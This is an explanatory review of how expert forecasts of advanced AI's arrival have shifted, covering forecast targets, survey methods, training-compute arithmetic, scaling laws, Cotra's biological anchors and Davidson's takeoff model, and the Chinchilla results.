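# How larger AI models and AI agents have changed expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

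## What the forecasts predict and what evidence they use

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every job that people now do. Researchers, professional forecasters and company executives have published them for decades, and since 2020 most of the dates have moved earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace a shift from mid-century dates towards the near term. Language models drafted this review, and staff of the research organisation RAND checked it. Since 2020, companies have also trained much larger models, and those models have begun to work as agents, which carry a task through many steps instead of answering a single question. How far these developments justify the new dates depends on what each forecaster was predicting and what evidence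 they used.

### Reading a timeline

A forecaster who gives a single year leaves out most of the forecast. The full version is a probability for each year. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that builds a mathematical model of AI progress. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave these odds for the arrival of an AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding:

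| Date | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 10% |
| Mid-2032 | 50% |
| 2085 | 90% |

The first row shows that Lifland gave the milestone a 10% chance of coming by mid-2027. The second row is the median, 2032, with half the probability before it and half after it. The forecast puts 40% on the five years before the median, 40% on the half-century after it, and the last 10% on later dates or never, so the median is not a prediction that the milestone will come in 2032. When a distribution is skewed toward later dates like this, its most likely year (the mode) usually falls before the median. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Lifland's group wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, around the year they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median.

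Some published medians also carry a condition that tends to fall off in retelling. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the expert median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, but only if AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their conditional 75% point, 2065, works out at about 60%. The unconditional median must then lie somewhere between the two dates. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

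To calculate the survey medians in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected three pairs of year and probability from each researcher, fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. Half the researchers supplied years for fixed probabilities, and the other half supplied probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years, although the format should not affect the forecast. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight in the headline year. Averaging also hides how much individuals disagree, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of answers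 alongside the average.

### Four targets

The forecasts that matter most for recent history predict four different milestones. The first two, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), come from the surveys that Grace and colleagues run. The third is AGI, as defined by the expert panel's test. The fourth is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, as worded in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

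| Target | Test | Outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service |
| FAOL | "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each one "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" | The same |
| AGI (expert panel) | A commercial system "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" | Physical work, and up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks |
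| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner "lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI for that work | Everything except coding |

The Automated Coder is a lower bar than its name suggests, because human engineers could still be useful when an AI meets it. In the version used in the AI Futures Project's model, the AI receives 5% of a present-day company's computing power, and the company loses all its human coders. The AI passes if work then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

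A person could give even odds to the Automated Coder by 2029, the panel's AGI by 2036 and HLMI by 2050 without contradicting themselves, because each target is harder than the one before. To get from the Automated Coder to the panel's AGI, AI has to spread from coding to law, accounting and management. To reach HLMI, machines must also wire houses and perform surgery for less than people charge, whereas under the panel's test they could cost five times as much. The person would contradict themselves only by giving a harder target better odds than an easier one by the same year.

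FAOL does not fit this ladder. The 2023 survey put even odds on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL by 2116, and a gap of more than sixty years has appeared in every round since 2016. The two dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the FAOL question followed several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents may also have pictured companies replacing their staff, although the instructions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues lend this last explanation some support, because they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which its wording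 rules out. A respondent who misread the question the same way could sensibly give both dates. AI Impacts has proposed merging the answers to the two questions but is only moderately confident that this is an improvement.

The labels "HLMI" and "AGI" don't reliably show which test a forecaster used. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that already used today's wording for HLMI, so its answers can be compared with later ones. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which required machines to beat only the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. "AGI" is even less precise. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes a 1997 definition that came out of work on international security and mentions military operations. The expert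 panel's announcement also describes its own test inconsistently, as beating the 90th percentile and, in a footnote by the Forecasting Research Institute, as beating top human performance, which is harder.

Computer scientists mostly forecast when the first working system will arrive, while economists mostly forecast its effects. Sarma and colleagues observe that a forecast of "AGI by 2030" and one of "no major effect on jobs before 2045" may therefore both be right. Forecasts also differ in their assumptions about politics. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project stated that its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

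### Parameters, training compute and agents

Forecasters have leaned on three kinds of evidence, roughly in the order in which each became available.

The oldest kind of evidence is model size. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the model over text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts each parameter slightly so that the model predicts the next token a little better. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

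Size alone leaves out how long the training lasted. Training compute covers both, as the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). To make one prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. Hence the usual rule:

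FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. FLOP here means total operations, not operations per second (FLOPS). A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would need a hundred years to do this, and a thousand such chips would need about five weeks. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation uses only the number of active parameters.

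By the same rule, a model half the size of GPT-3 trained on twice as much text would take the same amount of compute, so parameter count alone can be badly misleading. Outsiders can also estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and project it forward from spending plans. But compute is only an input, and better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. To turn compute into a date, a forecaster must also assume how much of it a human-level system needs, which no one has measured.

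Agents' abilities are evidence about output. An agent is a model run in a loop by software called a scaffold. For example, an agent might be told to fix a small program that calculates delivery dates and fails one of its automatic tests. At the start of each turn, the scaffold gives the model the instruction, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model first generates a short plan and a request to open the file with the date calculation. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the record, which ends the turn. On the next turn the model might produce a corrected line, and on the one after that a request to run the tests again. If they pass, the model writes a closing message and the loop stops. The model's parameters stay the same throughout the loop, and only the record changes between turns.

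Long tasks are hard for an AI agent because mistakes accumulate. If each turn had a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, the agent would complete a hundred-turn task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. This is a rough model, since real agents often notice an error message and recover, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible. The same gain would barely raise the agent's score on an exam of separate questions. Researchers therefore measure agents by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. To forecast an Automated Coder from the trend in time horizons, someone has to decide how long a time horizon would qualify, and the AI Futures Project has said it is unclear whether any finite length would.

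### Who makes the forecasts

Surveyed AI researchers work directly with the technology, and most have a smaller stake in a particular date than AI companies do. But forecasting is a separate skill, and the researchers' answers changed with the framing of the question, which suggests that many had not thought about it for long. People who expect a field to make great progress may also be more likely to join it.

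Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, a skill that researchers lack. They earned that record mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and many know little about AI. They have a good incentive to be right, but it is weak when a question may not be settled for decades.

Open forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine estimates from anyone who wants to take part, and their forecasts respond to news within days. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that Metaculus may attract people unusually interested in AI. It also criticises the site's four-part AGI question for requiring robotic skills that remote office work does not need while leaving out long independent projects. In real-money markets, bets on distant questions tie up funds for years, and a wealthy trader can move the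 price when few others are trading.

Model builders know the trends best and publish their assumptions, so others can test them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one of the 33 settings in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Data determine only some of the settings, and the rest are guesses. Model builders also have a reason to defend their earlier forecasts, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirm their views.

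Company leaders see systems months before anyone else, but predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon also helps them raise money and recruit staff. The same people decide to spend heavily on data centres, partly for fear of falling behind a rival, so that spending isn't independent evidence for their forecasts. These incentives don't make the leaders wrong. Todd, who scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, judged them only slightly too optimistic and found that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred.

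Sarma and colleagues take the shift to earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But the forecasts are not fully independent, since these forecasters all watch the same model releases and many read one another's forecasts. Some also belong to two groups. Lifland, whose odds for the Automated Coder appear above, was also a leader of Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters whose AGI estimate 80,000 Hours counts as a separate expert view.

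## Up to 2021: growing training runs, GPT-3 and forecasts based on computing power

### From brain speed to training compute

The earliest forecasts based on computing power estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, then predicted when an affordable computer would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina. He estimated how much computing it would take to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does, scaled that up to the size of the whole brain, and by the late 1990s had a figure of about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He then used the falling price of computers to predict when an affordable machine would reach that speed.

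*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists earlier forecasts based on computing power. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in the mid-2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. Developers still had to produce the program, which in machine learning takes vastly more computing than running it. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token, while its training took almost a trillion times as many. Forecasting from hardware therefore requires estimating when developers can afford the training, which in turn requires knowing how fast training runs are growing.

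OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave an influential estimate of that growth. When a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI's staff counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by each chip's speed and the length of the run, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, the long-standing trend in chip-making, it would have grown sevenfold.

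This growth came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, so budgets would eventually limit the trend. OpenAI thought that limit was far off, because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, judged the 3.4-month doubling time too fast and pointed to evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it. Data up to 2022 give a doubling time of 5.7 months. That is still much faster than Moore's law, but over five years it multiplies compute by about 1,500, compared with about 200,000 for a doubling time of 3.4 months.

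People also disagreed about what the trend meant. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that AGI might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that the data could equally support the opposite conclusion. If recent progress had taken 300,000 times more compute, each increase had produced less progress than people supposed, and progress would slow once budgets stopped growing so quickly. To settle this, researchers needed to know how much progress a given increase in compute would produce.

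### What the scaling laws predicted

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI answered that for one narrow measure. They trained many language models of different sizes, on different amounts of text, and recorded each model's loss. To calculate the loss, they took the probability that the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, and averaged the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. When they divided the compute well between model size and text, the loss L followed a power law in the compute C:

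L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the compute reduces the loss to 10^−0.05, or about 89%, of its old value. For a model with a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the correct token, this lowers the loss to 1.78 and raises the probability to about 17%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

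These gains were small for the money, but they were regular. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with no sign of levelling off, so a developer could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. This advice gave developers a reason to build very large models in 2020, though a DeepMind study corrected it in 2022.

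The law predicted a model's loss but not its abilities, which matter more for forecasting AGI. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy enough for a much weaker model to predict. A small improvement in the average could come from slightly better grammar everywhere or from a new ability to do arithmetic, and the formula does not distinguish the two. No one knew what loss a model would need to do a scientist's job, either. The scaling laws therefore made it more credible that extra compute would keep improving models, but they did not give a date for AGI.

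### GPT-3 as evidence

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, tested the trend at a new scale. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, and its loss was close to the curve set by the smaller models.

GPT-3's abilities were harder to predict than its loss. Earlier language models usually needed further training for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could put a few worked examples into the prompt and the model would often continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. When Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on arithmetic, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit sums right, and fewer than one in ten on anything harder. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the smooth curve for the loss. Human judges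 could distinguish GPT-3's short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. But GPT-3 did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-3 changed forecasters' views more if they had doubted that scaling would keep working than if they had already assumed it would. The essayist Gwern Branwen read it as strong evidence that scale alone might produce general intelligence, because a simple method had gained new abilities with size and had not yet hit diminishing returns. The blogger nostalgebraist accepted the same results but called the paper disappointing, arguing that GPT-3 was just a larger GPT-2 and that, when given only a few examples of a task, it often scored lower than smaller models with specialised training.

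Ajeya Cotra had assumed it. She was finishing her forecasting report when GPT-3 came out, and she had based it on the brain's computing power rather than on what current models could do. The report gave no clear expectation of what a model of GPT-3's size should manage, so GPT-3's performance could hardly count against it. Surveyed researchers' median date for HLMI also changed little, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to about 2060 in the 2022 survey, according to figures in Sarma and colleagues.

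### How much compute the biological anchors require

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when a developer could afford to train a model that counts as transformative AI (TAI). A model is transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on the model's effects, unlike the milestones used in the surveys and by the expert panel. In practice, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research.

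Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, then the year in which someone could pay for it. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra based the compute estimate on the human brain, the only existing example of general intelligence.

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A rough check is to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and signals cross each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Cotra raised her estimate to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for an artificial system because she thought the designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain.

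The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs during childhood and early adulthood, counted as its training run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what GPT-3's training took. Cotra did not believe a transformative model could be so close, because engineers' first versions of things found in nature are usually much less efficient, and some AI projects had already used a comparable amount of compute without transforming anything. She therefore raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP. By 2022 Google had trained a language model, PaLM, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it was not transformative, which ruled out the unadjusted figure.

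For the highest anchor, Cotra counted all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems. She assumed that the average ancestor had about the computing power of a nematode worm, around 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP each second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.

Between these lie three anchors that combine the brain's speed with what machine learning shows about training. They start from this formula:

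training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra estimated F at 10¹⁶. N, the number of data points needed for training, grows with the number of parameters. Based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters, she expected the model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

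H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to find out whether a small change to the model was an improvement. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after one word. A model that learns to run a research project might have to finish the project first. If H is one second, the median requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP. That works out at 10¹⁵ data points, or roughly 30 million years of experience at human speed. If H is a day, training takes almost 100,000 times as much. (This is a fact about training, and differs from the time horizon that researchers now use to measure agents.)

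Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years plausible, and called H her largest source of uncertainty. She thought models with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer-service calls and routine coding. But she suspected some human abilities, such as learning a difficult new subject efficiently, might need long horizons, because evolution had shaped them through generations that each lasted years.

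The last anchor also uses the brain's speed, but replaces the large parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome. Epoch AI gives the following medians and weights.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network | Brain speed, with the parameters and data of current methods | 10³² for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium, 10³⁷ for long | 65%, including 30% for medium |
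| Genome | Brain speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The weights are Cotra's judgements of how plausible each comparison is, rather than experimental results.

### Following one anchor to a date

For the second part, Cotra assumed that three trends would close the gap between what training required and what developers could afford. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that amount would double every 2.5 years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra based that limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for the same result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.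 She also capped the total improvement in prices and algorithms.

The medium-horizon anchor, which is given the most weight, puts the computation required for training at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. By 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶. The requirement is about 75 million times larger, a gap of 26 doublings.

Cheaper hardware adds 0.4 doublings a year, rising budgets add 0.5, and better algorithms add 0.3 to 0.5. At the combined rate of 1.2 to 1.4 doublings a year, the gap would close in 19 to 22 years if growth didn't slow. But around 2042 the budget for a single training run reaches its limit of about $400 billion, and can then grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra put at 3% a year. The anchor therefore becomes affordable in about 2044 with the faster rate of algorithmic progress, or about 2050 with the slower rate.

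The lifetime anchor, treated the same way, becomes affordable before 2030, while the evolution anchor is still unaffordable well after 2060. In the full model, Cotra replaced each median with a wide distribution and combined the distributions by weight. This gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford the training before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment in September 2020, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the key graphs by themselves.

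One early commenter there thought Cotra's compute requirements were much too high, but compared the framework to a climate model and called it the best thing anyone had written on timelines. The framework was attractive because critics could put in their own numbers. Someone who thought data was scarcer than compute, for example, could raise the requirement and then lower it over time at the rate they expected data collection to improve.

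### Objections to the method and to its inputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this approach in late 2021. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in a billion years of evolution, is almost no guide to how much engineers will need, because they will build AI in a different way. He also expected new ideas whose effects could not be modelled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more on existing methods, but by 1920 aeroplanes were common. Yudkowsky thought that if the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s to produce advanced AI, researchers would probably find better ones first.

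History supported Yudkowsky, since Moravec had used the same kind of reasoning and his forecast was wrong. In *Bio Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. In the same exchange, Open Philanthropy's side answers that its method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. That stability counts in the method's favor, although the date could still be wrong.

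Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerned assumptions the report did not make. On his blog Cold Takes, he wrote that the method was not meant to pinpoint the most likely year. A breakthrough in algorithms could bring transformative AI much sooner, and a shortage of suitable training tasks could delay it for a long time. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound" because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, and any better approach would be quicker.

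This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but if other routes could lead to transformative AI decades earlier than the model predicts, the model's median is too late to serve as an overall median. Yet Cotra's overall probabilities at the time were close to the model's output, so she was using it as more than a bound. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting earlier dates has not held up well so far either. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged in early 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no shift on the scale Yudkowsky expected had occurred. AI had progressed faster than the report implied largely because the existing approach had improved faster.

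Other critics accepted the framework and disputed the numbers. The weights are guesses spread over thirteen orders of magnitude, but they affect the estimated date less than that range suggests. In the worked example, lowering the requirement tenfold brings the date forward by only three to five years, because affordable compute grows exponentially and soon covers the difference. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. The weights do affect the chance of a very early or very late arrival, because the lifetime and evolution anchors account for most of the probability at those extremes.

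Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had found GPT-3 disappointing, argued that the seemingly elaborate model depended on one or two growth rates. Nostalgebraist mainly criticized the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper and mentioned algorithmic progress only as a further example, but algorithmic progress turned out to be the larger problem.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that matching a 2012 program's score took 44 times less compute in 2019, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on a narrow task with a clear score, and that nobody could directly optimise for a transformative model that did not exist. The adjustment seemed sensible but went in the wrong direction.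 Later estimates for leading AI models put the improvement at about threefold a year, compared with roughly 30% a year in Cotra's model. Alexander attributes the difference to the image task being an easy one on which researchers had already made most of the available gains.

If algorithms in the worked example improved threefold a year with no upper limit, the medium-horizon anchor would come within reach around 2035 instead of between 2044 and 2050. The anchor itself would have to be several thousand times lower to move the date that far.

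*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the assumptions in Cotra's model with superforecasters' answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The model gives about a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2050 with the median superforecaster's answers, compared with 46% with Cotra's own assumptions. These superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, so their later dates must come from expecting slower growth in spending or a slower fall in hardware prices.

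Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reworked the model in 2022 and got earlier dates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he gave 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI. He also objected that Cotra had entered the rates at which computing prices fall and algorithms improve as single numbers. He argued that this left out the uncertainty in those rates, so the forecast's range was too narrow and the probability of a very early arrival was too low.

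### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and now gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

The change she ranked first was in what the model would need to do. She had pictured a model that could automate science in general, but came to think that automating most AI research would be enough. Suppose human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first built AI systems that made their field move ten times as fast, the remaining work would take one year. Automating a single field should also need a smaller model than automating all of science.

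The lower bar also led Cotra to give substantial weight to a new anchor, in which developers simply scale up a language model to about the size of the brain with a horizon of around one second. Code suits short-horizon training because huge amounts of it exist and a computer can test it immediately, and an AI that speeds up AI research does not have to learn unfamiliar subjects as efficiently as a person does.

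She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed. Correcting this error alone would bring the worked example forward by three to five years. In her original model, hardware and algorithms improved at fixed rates, although profitable AI would attract more investment in both, and AI might do some of the research.

New evidence about AI came lower on the list. Deep learning had continued to scale, but the report had already assumed it would, so the update was modest. Models had beaten forecasters' predictions on some benchmarks, though Cotra was unsure how much that should count. Some developments pointed to later dates. Businesses were using language models less than she had expected, and DeepMind's 2022 correction to the scaling laws implied that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had thought. The correction let developers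 train better models with the same computing power, but it pushed Cotra's forecast later because her method fixes the model's size first and then estimates the computing power needed to train it.

So most of the ten-year change came from reconsidering what would count as transformative and from correcting inputs, rather than from the two years of results between the forecasts. Cotra acknowledged that she had a reason to revise too little, because a large change would make her earlier judgement look worse. She also acknowledged pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends and colleagues expected transformative AI soon and she rarely heard from anyone who thought her dates were too early.

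Readers found it odd that Cotra's new numbers imply a chance of nearly 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended expecting some slowdown, because companies could not keep multiplying their training budgets for decades, but she dated it only roughly, to the 2040s or 2050s. One reader replied that her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would begin around 2040. Cotra has continued to revise her forecasts in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she found that her forecasts from that January were already much too conservative by March.

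### What Davidson's model changed

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built the missing feedback into a model he published in 2023. He was mainly interested in takeoff, the period from when AI has a large effect on the economy to when it can do everything people do. He defined its start as the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and its end as the point when AI could automate all of them.

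Whereas Cotra's model has a single threshold of training compute, Davidson's has AI taking over tasks gradually as compute and algorithms improve. His central assumption was that full automation would need 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2020, and that AI able to do the first 20% of tasks would need about 10,000 times less. The model runs forward in small steps. In each step, AI does some of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms, which speeds up both and lets AI take over more tasks in the next step. Investors also spend more after early successes. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the process, because research has to wait for people to do them.

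With these central assumptions, takeoff lasted about three years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the feedback moved Davidson's median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. This shift did not rely on any new measurement of what AI could do.

The model's forecast still depended on the growth rates it started with. In 2025 John Crox compared those rates with data from Epoch AI, which estimated that effective compute, the combined gain from more computing and better algorithms, was growing about 10.7-fold a year. More computing contributed a factor of 3.6, and better algorithms a factor of 3. When Epoch AI's rates replaced Davidson's, the model's date for AGI moved again, from 2043 to 2030.

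## 2022 and 2023: model size loses its meaning, the first agents appear and surveyed researchers move their dates

Cotra's method began with the size of a transformative model, about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and calculated the cost of training from that. Companies and newspapers also compared models by size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, had 280 billion. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that a model a quarter of Gopher's size outperformed it.

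### Chinchilla

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Increasing model size and training text at the same rate gave the lowest losses. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model five times as large on twice the text. The new result is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two and Gopher on about one.

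To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about as much compute as training Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60%. Forecasters in a 2021 contest had expected the best model to reach about 63% by June 2023.

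Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Here is what the formula gives for four models, with training compute from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

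| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 0.15 | 0.18 |

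Gopher's extra 105 billion parameters over GPT-3 bought almost nothing, because lack of text was causing most of the avoidable loss. (Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the fitted constants. Their corrected values roughly halve the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla but don't reverse it.)

The last row is a model that Meta released in February 2023. It is 13 times smaller than GPT-3 and took about a quarter of the compute to train, yet Meta found that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta deliberately trained it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This takes more training compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but a smaller model costs less to run, and running a popular model soon costs more than training it did.

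### What a parameter count can still tell a forecaster

Mixture-of-experts models made parameter totals even harder to compare. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each of the main layers contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses one or two of them to process each token. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only about 97 billion of them for any one token. It had about seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used little more than half as many per token. Two years later the French company Mistral released a model that had 47 billion parameters and used 13 billion for each token. It outscored Meta's ordinary 70-billion-parameter model on most tests.

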